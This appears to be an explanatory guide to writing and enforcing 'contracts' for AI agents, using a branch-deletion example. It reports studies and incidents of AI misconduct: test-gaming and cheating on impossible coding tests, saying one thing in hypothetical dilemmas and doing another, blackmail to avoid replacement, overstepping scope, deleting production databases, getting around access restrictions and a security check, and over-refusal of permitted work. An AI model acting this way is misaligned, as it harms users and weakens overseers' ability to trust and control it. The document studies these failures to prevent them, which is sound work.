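1 − (share corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

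A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If it corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Users of a commercial agent usually can't insert a word into its reply, but they can start a new session and present the plan as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* proposes this kind of separation for reviewing finished work.

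The benefit may be small for the errors models make on their own. Tsui planted most of the errors in these tests. When models had made the errors themselves and left them uncorrected, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them once the errors were presented as the user's. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. Tsui also found that the data used to train reasoning models contains far more examples of self-correction, so current reasoning models probably have smaller blind spots.

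A second model can be fairly good at criticising a plan. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), models judged plans for household tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the faulty or missing steps, and 93% of the problems it flagged were real. DeepSeek-R1 found only 68% but raised no false alarms.

### When false alarms cancel the gain

A critic that looks harder for faults will usually raise more false alarms. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports how often a verifier rejected wrong and correct outcomes of finished customer-service tasks. In retail, it rejected 61% of the wrong outcomes and 17% of the correct ones. In a small airline pilot, it again rejected 61% of the wrong outcomes, but also 7 of the 17 correct ones.

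A false alarm isn't always harmful. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) distinguishes cases in which the agent succeeds despite the unjustified criticism from cases in which the criticism leads it to fail. Both possibilities can go into a simple calculation. Let

- s be the share of first plans that are sound,
- d the share of faulty plans that the critic catches,
- r the share of those that the agent then repairs,
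- f the share of sound plans that the critic rejects, and
- h the share of those that the agent then spoils.

The change in the success rate is

(1 − s)·d·r − s·f·h.

Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, of which 80 are sound. The critic catches 12 of the 20 faulty plans (60%), and the agent repairs half of them, which adds 6 sound plans. The critic also wrongly rejects 12 of the 80 sound plans (15%), and the agent spoils half of those when it revises them, which removes 6. The agent still has 80 sound plans, so it has done extra work without succeeding more often.

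The same critic would add about 11 successes per 100 plans for an agent whose first plans are sound half the time, but would lose about 6 for one whose first plans are sound 95% of the time. Critique can therefore improve results on difficult tasks and worsen them on easy ones.

The success rate also gives every failure the same weight. The critique is well worth having if each of the 6 repaired plans would have set a colleague back a week and each of the 6 spoiled ones merely leaves test/login in place, but not if the agent responds to a false alarm by choosing a more destructive command.

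### Agents that use tools

*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested critique on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching the web and reading files. A critic examined the agent's plan before the agent acted, and again whenever the agent changed it. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks solved rose from 46.06% to 58.18%, and the cost rose by 18%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share solved rose from 50.30% to 59.39%.

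Most of the gain depended on giving the critic a short list of planning errors drawn from earlier runs. Without the list, GPT-4.1 solved 50.30% of tasks, hardly more than the 49.70% it solved with Self-Refine or Reflexion. When it couldn't change plans midway, it solved 51.52%. Each task had only one scored attempt, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

The critic in PreFlect found fault with 74.44% of the plans. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that most plans contain critical errors, but nobody checked the critic's verdicts independently. The agent solved 46% of the tasks without any critique. If the critic rejected first plans at the same 74.44% rate, then in at least a fifth of all tasks it rejected a first plan even though the agent would have solved the task without critique.

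Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, criticise each action that would change something, just before it runs. Their system, BlackSwan, takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper's example that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Before each such action, the agent

1. states what the action should achieve,
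2. lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, without looking anything up, and
3. tests each suspicion against what it has already seen or by running commands that only read.

If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drops the action and writes a different one. Before deleting the branch, for example, it might suspect that test/payments has commits missing from the main branch, which it can check with one command.

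The main test used 417 difficult tasks from AppWorld, the simulated apps that Gupta and colleagues also used. Qwen3.5-27B, with its thinking mode on, solved 58.4% of the tasks without verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The tasks come in groups of three variants, and the share of groups in which the agent solved all three rose from 43.2% to 72.4%. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence that an action's requirements hold, solved 63.5% in Oh and colleagues' reconstruction and 69.8% in the original report.

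A further experiment, with thinking off, varied what the critic asked and when it committed itself:

| Question | Concerns listed before testing (% solved) | Concerns formed during testing (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| What must hold for this action? | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Asking how the action could be wrong helped only when the agent wrote down its suspicions before checking them. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent that raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to raise the ones it expects to dismiss. The result supports keeping the two steps separate in a prompt. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a premortem.

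BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. The success rate still rose, probably because an agent whose action is rejected can usually just look again and retry. BlackSwan was more selective about the action that ends a task, rejecting 20.7% in failed tasks and 2.9% in successful ones. On three of the four models, it completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the unverified agent, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The most common error was still that the agent never attempted a change it should have made.

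### Plan modes in coding agents

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and writes a plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compares the plan modes in Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline. In all four, the user switches the mode on and off, the agent can only read the code while planning, and it asks clarifying questions first.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one such mode. The main agent hands the planning to a second agent that has no tools for writing. The user then reviews the finished plan and either approves it or sends it back with comments. In an earlier design, the main agent switched itself into a read-only state, but it sometimes failed to switch back and someone had to intervene.

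A plan mode lets the user criticise the plan, but the agent doesn't necessarily criticise it too. Developers seem to value the chance to review plans, as *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they concentrated their supervision on the planning stage. Some had the agent interview them about missing details, and some compared several agents' plans, treating disagreements as signs of a weak assumption.

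Evidence that planning first improves the result is much weaker. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which tests agents on programs they have to keep extending, compared a "just solve" prompt with one that also told the agent to plan before coding. For each of GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, neither prompt was ahead on every score. The planning prompt didn't ask the agent to criticise its plan. In a small pilot, *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) found that planning lowered performance when the harness also verified the agent's work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) looked at plan files in open-source projects and calls their effect on outcomes the most pressing open question.

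Agents may also depart from a good plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a study of software-repair agents, describes an agent that went straight from exploring the code to changing it and then submitted the result, skipping the other phases of its plan. If the user approves a plan to check for unmerged commits before deleting, the agent still has to make that check.

### Facts that no critique can find

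When an agent criticises its plan, it can use only the prompt, the environment and the model's own knowledge. It can't discover which branches the user meant, or that a colleague mentioned over lunch that work on payments would resume on Monday. At best, the agent notices that its plan depends on something it doesn't know, and asks.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that BlackSwan can't resolve a request with several plausible meanings, and may raise the same doubt repeatedly. They suggest referring such doubts to the user. In the version they tested, a suspicion that the agent could neither confirm nor dismiss didn't block the action. That is reasonable when only running the command can settle the doubt, such as whether the network will fail. But an agent that suspects the user may not have meant test/payments, and finds no evidence either way, could still delete it under this rule. A prompt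 for irreversible work should include the opposite rule: "If you can't settle a doubt by looking, and I couldn't undo the command, don't run it until I've answered."

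## Explicit prohibitions that agents break

Suppose the user adds "Do not delete any branch with unmerged work" to the branch request, and the agent deletes test/payments anyway. To prevent a repeat, the user needs to know why it happened. Clearer wording may help if the agent misread the clause, but not if the clause had dropped out of the session. There are four likely causes:

| Cause | How it could lead to the deletion | Evidence for it |
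|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands the clause | It takes "unmerged" to mean that nobody has asked for a merge | Its reasoning gives the clause a wrong meaning, or clearer wording ends the breaches |
| The clause drops out of context | The harness condenses the session, and the summary omits the clause | The clause is missing from the model's input at the time of the breach |
| Another instruction outweighs the clause | A project file tells agents to remove all test branches before a release | The agent cites the other instruction, or keeps the clause once the prompt says which has priority |
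| The agent knowingly disregards the clause | It writes that the clause protects test/payments, then deletes the branch to finish sooner | Its reasoning accepts that the clause applies and cites no instruction against it |

"Knowingly" here refers only to what the agent writes in its reasoning, which is imperfect evidence because that reasoning can leave out what actually influenced its choice. The last two causes are also hard to separate, because the task is itself an instruction, and an agent that breaks a rule to finish it is still following that instruction. The best practical test is to add a sentence to the prompt that ranks the rule above the task. If the breaches stop, the agent was probably resolving a conflict that the prompt had left open.

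### Misread clauses, lost clauses and habits

A model that otherwise obeys a prohibition can break it when the situation is ambiguous. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated scenarios in which a rule prohibited certain transfers. Mistral 7B, a small older model, obeyed the rule in the plain scenarios but made or attempted prohibited transfers in 76% of the ambiguous ones, a pattern consistent with misunderstanding.

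Llama 3.1 70B never recommended a breach in words, but when it had tools it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of the plain scenarios and 85% of the ambiguous ones. Its advice was right, so a misreading of the rule presumably doesn't explain its breaches in the plain scenarios, and their cause is unknown.

The clearest evidence that agents break instructions because they lose them from context comes from compaction tests by Wang and colleagues. Agents deleted emails far more often when the summary left out the user's instruction.

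Some breaches fit none of the four causes. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes small models that decide which pieces of information to release. In one pair of runs, an agent using Qwen3.5-4B refused to send a restricted email address after answering two questions about room numbers, but sent it after correctly sending two permitted addresses. The agent seems to have continued its own pattern. By analogy, an agent that has properly deleted three merged branches may be more likely to delete an unmerged fourth.

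### Tests that no agent can pass honestly

The best-known early experiments on explicit prohibitions gave mixed results. In June 2025 Anthropic put models in a fictional company, where an agent facing replacement could blackmail an executive whose affair it had discovered. Telling the agent not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail substantially but didn't end it. The scenario was highly contrived, and the researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to reach its goal. That month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that telling OpenAI's o3 not to cheat made little difference on a task where it often cheated.

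Later that year, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating easier to measure by changing the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description of the program. An agent can pass such a test only by breaking an instruction, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on a set of short programming problems. All four included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS." The loosest asked for a program that followed the description and passed all tests. The strictest told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not adapt its code to pass that test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as much as 92% with the looser prompts to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%.

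One of the looser prompts left out the competing demand to pass all tests, but both models still cheated more than 85% of the time with it. The strictest prompt also told the agent what to do if a test was faulty, which probably explains much of that prompt's effect.

Stricter wording helped much less on repairs to real software projects. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Opus usually cheated by editing the tests, so even with the strictest prompt it probably broke the explicit ban on editing them in about four tasks out of ten. When agents could also end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus improved much less.

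### Newer models on the same kind of test

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment with models from 2026. They wrote 20 small Python exercises, such as recognising a palindrome, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification, said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and prohibited changes to the test file. Each model made 120 attempts. The last column counts the cheating attempts in which the agent's report clearly explained the conflict.

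| Model | Cheated | Edited the test file | Explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |

Agents broke the explicit prohibition by editing the test file in only 27 of 840 attempts. In the other attempts counted in these cheating rates, they obeyed the prohibition but violated the specification by writing code that fitted the faulty test. The branch contract prohibits merging as well as deletion so that banning one violation doesn't leave another open.

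In 97% of the cheating attempts, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted, and in 34% it called its own approach a hack or cheating. Forgetting can't explain these results, and misunderstanding explains few of them. Some agents that edited the test file argued that the prohibition didn't apply. DeepSeek, for example, suggested that it might be "a standard instruction that's there for the normal case". An agent could reason the same way about the branches, deciding that the ban on deleting unmerged work was meant for active branches and that test/payments looks abandoned.

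Ozer and Nti then used a short added instruction to tell the agent to follow the specification over a conflicting test, leave that test failing and explain the conflict. They described such a report as an acceptable outcome. The five models that had cheated did so in 88% of comparable attempts without the instruction and in none of 200 with it. This suggests that most of the cheating came from agents following one instruction at the expense of another.

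Each of the five models made only 40 attempts with the new instruction, so any one of them could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 7%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the permission to fail. Ozer and Nti also added this comparison after the main experiment. Their instruction described the exact conflict the agent was about to meet, and users can write such an instruction only for conflicts they foresee.

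Warning agents that a person would review every change was less effective. Kimi's cheating rate fell from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97% to 75%, but the rates of the other three models that cheated hardly changed.

Asking a model whether it will follow a rule is no substitute for testing whether it does. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 200 hypothetical dilemmas each, and both models rejected the shortcut every time. GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated in 86% of the coding attempts, and Kimi K3 in 69%.

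### Stating what the agent may touch

Contradictions like the ones planted in these tests are unusual in ordinary work. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used tasks that were closer to the branch request and that an agent could complete without breaking any rule. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains both rubbish and the only backup of some production credentials. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 such scenarios and ran each with and without a section stating what the user had consented to, changing nothing else. The table shows how often Claude Code took at least one action outside its authorised scope.

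| Model in Claude Code | No scope statement (%) | Scope statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.1 | 3.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 17.1 | 0.0 |

Without the statement, the agents had no explicit clause to break, so they overstepped by guessing wrong about the limits. The remaining 3.9% is only 3 of 76 runs, too few to say much about the causes.

Qu and colleagues regard stating the limits in the prompt as a problem for testing, because the agent no longer has to infer them, but users benefit for the same reason. The benefit may be smaller in general than the table suggests. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording and the contents of the folders, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

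The scoring program also flagged some runs wrongly. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the program had flagged were not oversteps, though it had missed no oversteps.

### Deadlines, fines and claims of permission

Other parts of a prompt can outweigh a rule without contradicting it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company chat. The system prompt described an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. Certified suppliers cost almost twice as much as uncertified ones and delivered later.

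When the prompt stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models always recommended one, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, but it changed little for most models. Some models seem to treat a small fine as the price of breaking a rule, so a user who writes "deleting test/payments would cost us about an hour" next to a prohibition may weaken that prohibition.

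Mentioning a deadline had the largest effect. In the hardest version of that test, no model complied in more than 9% of trials. When the researchers added "you must follow all applicable laws and regulations regardless of user request", Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time, four models complied in 35–45% of trials, and the other seven complied in 16% or fewer.

These figures overstate how readily agents break an explicit rule. In the deadline test, the prompt mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation but didn't use the commanding wording that nearly all the models had obeyed. Okamoto and colleagues also counted any choice of an uncertified supplier as a violation, even when the prompt said certification wasn't mandatory.

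In one study, the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations, so they usually had not overlooked it. In some of these trials, however, they may have correctly concluded that it left them a choice.

An agent may also break a prohibition if it is told it has permission. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server but met a notice denying them access. When the system prompt added that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o stopped at the notice in only 20% of runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still stopped every time. GPT-4o may not have been wrong, because an owner can normally waive such a notice. A user who wants a prohibition to hold despite later claims of permission needs to say so in the prompt and specify who may lift it.

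### What an incomplete reduction is worth

Agents still broke most of these prohibitions some of the time, but a large reduction in breaches is valuable even when it is incomplete. In Qu and colleagues' 76 scenarios, a scope statement cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's oversteps by three quarters. Over 100 similar clean-ups, that would mean about 4 oversteps instead of 16. If each took an hour to repair, the statement would save about 12 hours of repairs and take a few minutes to write.

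The same figures are much less reassuring if one overstep would destroy something irreplaceable. If each run independently has a 3.9% chance of an overstep, the chance of getting through 50 runs without one is 0.961⁵⁰, or about 14%. Without the statement, it would be about 0.02%. The statement helps a lot, but an overstep is still likely, so the user also needs a limit that software enforces.

A user may also trust the agent more after adding a prohibition. If they respond to the lower rate of oversteps by giving it four times as many unsupervised tasks, it will overstep about as many times as before.

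### Incidents outside the laboratory

Incidents show that the damage happens in practice, but they are poor evidence about its causes because nobody can rerun them with a different prompt.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database even though the user had declared a freeze on changes. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. The cause is unknown. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence because a model produces such an explanation after the event, from the text of the conversation.

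Qu and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident in which a Cursor agent running a Claude model erased PocketOS's production database and the backups stored beside it. The agent ran the destructive command without asking a person to confirm it, which explains why nobody caught the mistake but not why the agent made it.

In 2026, OpenClaw, a personal agent, reportedly deleted emails from a user's inbox after the user had asked it to confirm before acting. The request had reportedly dropped out of its context when the agent condensed its history, as happened to clauses in the compaction tests.

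Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Any of the four causes could explain those failures.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a fuller account of an earlier internal model, which could work alone for very long periods. The model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around restrictions on outside access to do so.

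The best explanation for this case is that one instruction outweighed another. A precedence clause might have helped ("Post only to Slack, even if the benchmark's instructions differ"), although the model also kept trying after the restrictions blocked it. Earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission when they met the same restrictions, but they may have been just as ready to follow the wrong instruction and only less able to carry it out.

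OpenAI also reports a clearer case of a model knowingly disregarding a restriction. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was deliberately getting around a security check, though this was a technical control, not a clause in its prompt. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer.

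OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding new safeguards. It had closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

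## Clauses requested in words and clauses enforced by software

Agents that break explicit prohibitions support the objection that a contract prompt isn't really a contract, because nothing makes the model keep it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that an agent's instructions, policies and agreements are all text, and text alone can't make it comply. Legal sanctions have little effect on an agent either, and compensation wouldn't restore a colleague's deleted work.

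The objection is correct for any clause that exists only in the prompt. But software can enforce some clauses while others remain requests, so the user needs to consider what would happen if the model ignored each one.

### Three strengths of a clause

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* sorts clauses by how strongly the program around the model makes them hold:

- Prompt-only: nothing checks the clause, as in the branch contract so far. The clause fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows some other text.
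- Code-checked: the program tests the clause and rejects or repairs anything that violates it. The clause fails only if the check is faulty.
- Capability-bound: the agent lacks the means to break the clause, for instance because the harness never gave it the necessary tool.

A capability-bound clause can't fail unless the agent has another way to do what the clause forbids. For example, an agent without a tool for deleting branches can still delete one if it has a command shell.

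In the branch example, the repository's owner can protect release-2.4 on the shared server, which then blocks its deletion. If the agent's account can't lift that protection, the prohibition on deleting the branch from the server is capability-bound. The agent could still delete the copy on the user's computer, but the server's copy would remain.

For the target clause, a small program in the harness can read each delete command and reject it unless test/login is the only branch it names. That makes the clause code-checked. The program has to compare the full list of names, because `git branch -D test/login test/payments` also contains the permitted name. It would still miss a deletion inside a script the agent had written. For more certainty, a user can replace the shell with a tool that can delete only test/login, which makes the clause capability-bound.

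The clause "Delete only what is no longer needed" can only be requested in the prompt, because a program could not check it without information about what the colleague plans to do with test/payments.

The next table gives a practical strength for each part of the branch contract, assuming the agent keeps its shell.

| Clause | Strength | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: remove one finished branch | Prompt-only | Nothing |
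| Target: test/login | Code-checked | A comparison of branch names before each deletion |
| Preconditions: merged, and all the user's own work | Code-checked | A count of missing commits and a list of authors |
| Permissions: list, read, delete test/login | Code-checked | A list of permitted commands |
| Prohibition: don't delete release-2.4 from the server | Capability-bound | Branch protection |
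| Prohibition: don't change any other branch | Code-checked | A comparison of each command with the permitted ones |
| Postcondition: every other branch is unchanged | Code-checked | A comparison of the branch lists from before and after |
| Precedence: follow the stricter rule | Prompt-only | Nothing |
| Missing information: stop if a check fails | Code-checked in part | The program can stop the deletion, but the agent has to explain the problem |

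The postcondition check runs too late to prevent damage, but it can help repair it. If a program has recorded every branch's latest commit, it can recreate a deleted branch as long as Git still has the commit.

A software check can also fail to quite match its clause. Git's ordinary delete command is similar to the contract's precondition in that it refuses to delete an unmerged branch, but if the branch is linked to a copy on the server, Git compares it with that copy instead of the main line. It will then delete a branch whose commits are all on the server, even if none has reached the main line.

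### What 40 agent systems enforce

Such mismatches are common. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, published in October 2026, covers 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply, in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. Developers, rather than users, wrote these prompts, but they too must choose how strongly to enforce each clause, and they can add a check more easily.

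The researchers found 5,017 constraints in the programs, of which 78% were checked by code or enforced by limits on the agent's capabilities. But 67% of the 1,617 constraints placed in the prompts were only requested. No program could check some of these, such as a request to reason carefully, but code could have checked 268 of them because they concerned only form, such as the maximum length of a list. In one trading system, the prompt specifies at most eight indicators with exact names, while the program checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

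Counting the checks in a program doesn't reveal which ones are missing. The researchers therefore needed a list of what each call site ought to enforce, and it couldn't come from the code. They used four agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The first agent read the code around the call and described what the call had to achieve. Its description had to remain true if somebody replaced the current prompt, parser and checks.
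2. The second saw only that description. It listed ways the call could fail and proposed constraints to prevent them. Each constraint needed a concrete example of a failure that would occur without it, and it couldn't forbid legitimate behaviour or repeat another constraint.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforced.
4. The fourth compared the two lists and marked each expected constraint as satisfied, partly covered, enforced too late or too weakly, missing, or contradicted by the code.

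When a program asks a model which branch to delete, the second agent might propose the constraint that the user must have authorised the branch. If the program checks only that the branch exists, the fourth agent would mark that constraint as partly covered.

Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed every description, expected contract and comparison, and a third settled their disagreements. They reviewed the expected contracts without access to the code.

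The programs failed to fully meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. They partly covered 39% of the total and missed 15% altogether. Only 5.3% of call sites met their whole contract, although 82% had code checks both before and after the call. The programs mostly checked the form of a reply, such as whether it could be parsed, and less often its meaning, such as whether the proposed action was among those on offer. Only 25% of the constraints expected to have a capability limit had one. Another 40% had a code check instead, and 8% had only an instruction in the prompt.

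The 5.3% is a strict measure, because call sites had between five and six expected constraints on average and a single partial one fails the whole contract. The researchers also screened out 83% of the gaps as no danger to security, though some of these would still make a run fail or lower its quality. They triggered 38 of the remaining faults. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and closed 23 of the faults completely. In three cases they also tried labelling untrusted text in the prompt, which worked once, failed once and had nothing to prevent in the third.

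The least certain part of the study is the list of expected constraints. The two reviewers agreed closely on it, scoring 0.95 on AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, a more familiar measure, was only 0.60. The researchers attribute this to nearly every item being correct, which can make kappa low even when reviewers rarely disagree. A bigger limitation is that the reviewers were correcting a model's draft, so their agreement doesn't show that two people starting from scratch would write the same contract.

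If the drafts were too strict, the true share of unmet constraints is below 63%. If the descriptions repeated assumptions from the code, the true share is higher, because the expected contracts would have the same omissions as the code. The reviewers found 48 such descriptions, but excluding them changed the result by less than one percentage point. The exact percentages are debatable, but the contracts would have to be very different to eliminate the gap between 82% and 5.3%.

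### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes writing the whole contract in a form that software can monitor while the agent works. A contract is a tuple

C = (P, I, G, R).

P is the set of preconditions. I is the set of invariants, which here are conditions on the state of the world, such as "release-2.4 exists". G is the set of governance policies, which are conditions on the agent's actions, such as "no forced deletions". R is the recovery mechanism, which defines what to do after certain violations. Invariants and governance policies can be hard, meaning a single violation breaks the contract, or soft, meaning the agent may violate them briefly if it then recovers.

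Since no one can guarantee a model's output, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if, once the preconditions hold,

- with probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step of the session, and
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints being met falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

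Suppose a contract has ten soft constraints, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent may violate one soft constraint at a time. If it violates two, it has three steps to get back to one. It must stay within these limits for the whole session in at least 99% of sessions.

Recovery matters because small risks add up over the steps of a session, just as they do over repeated attempts. An agent that complies with probability q = 0.99 at each of T = 100 independent steps complies throughout only 37% of the time. If recovery repairs a share r of the violations, the probability that none goes unrepaired is at least

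1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r),

which is 95% for r = 0.95. The calculation helps only with violations that somebody can repair. An agent can add a missing branch list to its report, but it may be unable to restore a colleague's only copy of test/payments.

Bhardwaj tested the system on seven models acting as financial advisers in six-turn conversations. Each model had 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without. In the contract sessions, the system prompt contained the rules and a monitor checked every reply, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The baseline sessions had neither rules nor active monitoring. The main result is that the monitor detected 5.2–6.8 soft violations per contract session, which the baselines "miss entirely".

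The baseline had no rules and no active monitor, so it was bound to detect no violations while it ran. Bhardwaj later put the recorded baseline sessions through the same evaluator, which found at most 0.30 soft violations per session. Either the agents without a contract broke the soft rules far less often than the agents with one, or the evaluator worked differently on the two sets and the counts aren't comparable. Either way, the figures don't show that the contract revealed violations that were also present in the baseline.

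The counts are also unusually regular. For GPT-5.2, the published average and effect size fit 28 sessions with exactly six violations and two sessions with seven, or about one violation per turn. It looks as if nearly every reply failed the same rule, rather than the agent slipping occasionally. When Bhardwaj switched off recovery for four models in a further test, their average numbers of soft violations stayed the same to two decimal places. This is surprising if these were separate sessions, as the paper states. There is no sign that recovery reduced violations.

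Agents followed hard rules slightly more often with the contract (97.3% on average) than without it (96.1%). But the system only logged violations of these rules and didn't prevent or correct them, so the rules were in effect only requests in the prompt.

Bhardwaj also has a commercial interest in the system. The paper is marked "Patent pending", and release of the software and benchmark is subject to intellectual property clearance, which limits independent checking. The definitions still usefully separate clauses that must never fail from those whose failure an agent can correct. Bhardwaj found incidentally that terms such as "prohibited" and "session termination" set off a cloud provider's content filter, which blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions until he switched to a less restrictive filter. He also softened the wording.

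### From a sentence to a checkable rule

Before software can enforce a clause, somebody has to translate it into conditions that a program can test. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this with assume-guarantee contracts, which separate what the agent may assume about its surroundings from what it must guarantee. One of the paper's examples is a refund policy that, in ordinary language, might read, "Get approval before giving a refund, and never refund more than $42."

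The translation first ties the words to events that the program can observe. A refund is a call to the refund tool, and the amount is a number in that call. Approval is another recorded event. The guarantee then has two parts:

- (not refund) until approval
- always: if refund, then amount ≤ 42

Suppose approval has been recorded and the agent proposes a refund of $50. The approval condition is met, but the refund exceeds the $42 limit, so the program blocks the call before any money moves. It can also return a message explaining which rule the agent broke and what to do next. The contract might include an assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the service supplies bad data, the program records a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

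The translation also exposes choices that the sentence left open. In this logic, "until" requires approval to occur eventually, so a session in which nobody wants a refund would violate the rule. Elsewhere, Xiao and colleagues use a version of the ordering rule that also accepts sessions with no refund. The limit applies to each refund separately, so two refunds of $40 would pass. If the policy's author meant $42 in total, the rule needs a running sum. A branch rule such as "no deletion until the count of missing commits is 0" can also fail, because somebody could add a commit between the count and the deletion.

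The effort can be worthwhile. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks, each with a written procedure. The table shows the percentages of permitted tasks the agent completed and of forbidden tasks on which it was correctly stopped.

| How the procedure was applied | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91 | 32 |
| Written in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
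| A second model judged each call | 24 | 98 |
| A program checked each call | 90 | 98 |

The written procedure prevented forbidden actions nearly as well as the program did, but it also made the agent refuse a lot of permitted work. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the written procedure stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the program still stopped 98%. The benchmark favours the program because the procedures come as exact conditions, which are easy to translate into code. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the system.

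### What remains for the prompt

Some clauses can't be enforced only because the checking program lacks the information it needs. For another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a program could check from the agent's tool calls, and left out rules that depend on database records. A program with access to those records could probably check many of the omitted rules too.

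Other clauses depend on a judgement that nobody can state exactly, such as whether a branch is "no longer needed". A user could replace that phrase with "merged, and unchanged for 90 days", which a program can test, but the new rule would keep a branch merged last week that nobody wants and delete an old one that a colleague still consults every month.

A program can hand such judgements to a model. Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties to a contract appoint an "expert" in advance, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and accept its verdict as true. In their example, a travel agent may book only hotels that the expert has rated at least 7 out of 10. The program enforces the threshold exactly, but the rating is a model's answer to a prompt. Bhardwaj's system likewise enforces a rule that a reply's tone must score at least 0.7, but something else has to compute the score.

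For the branches, these obligations remain in words:

- Delete only what is no longer needed.
- Ask me if my request could mean more than one thing.
- If you notice a danger that these rules don't mention, stop and tell me.
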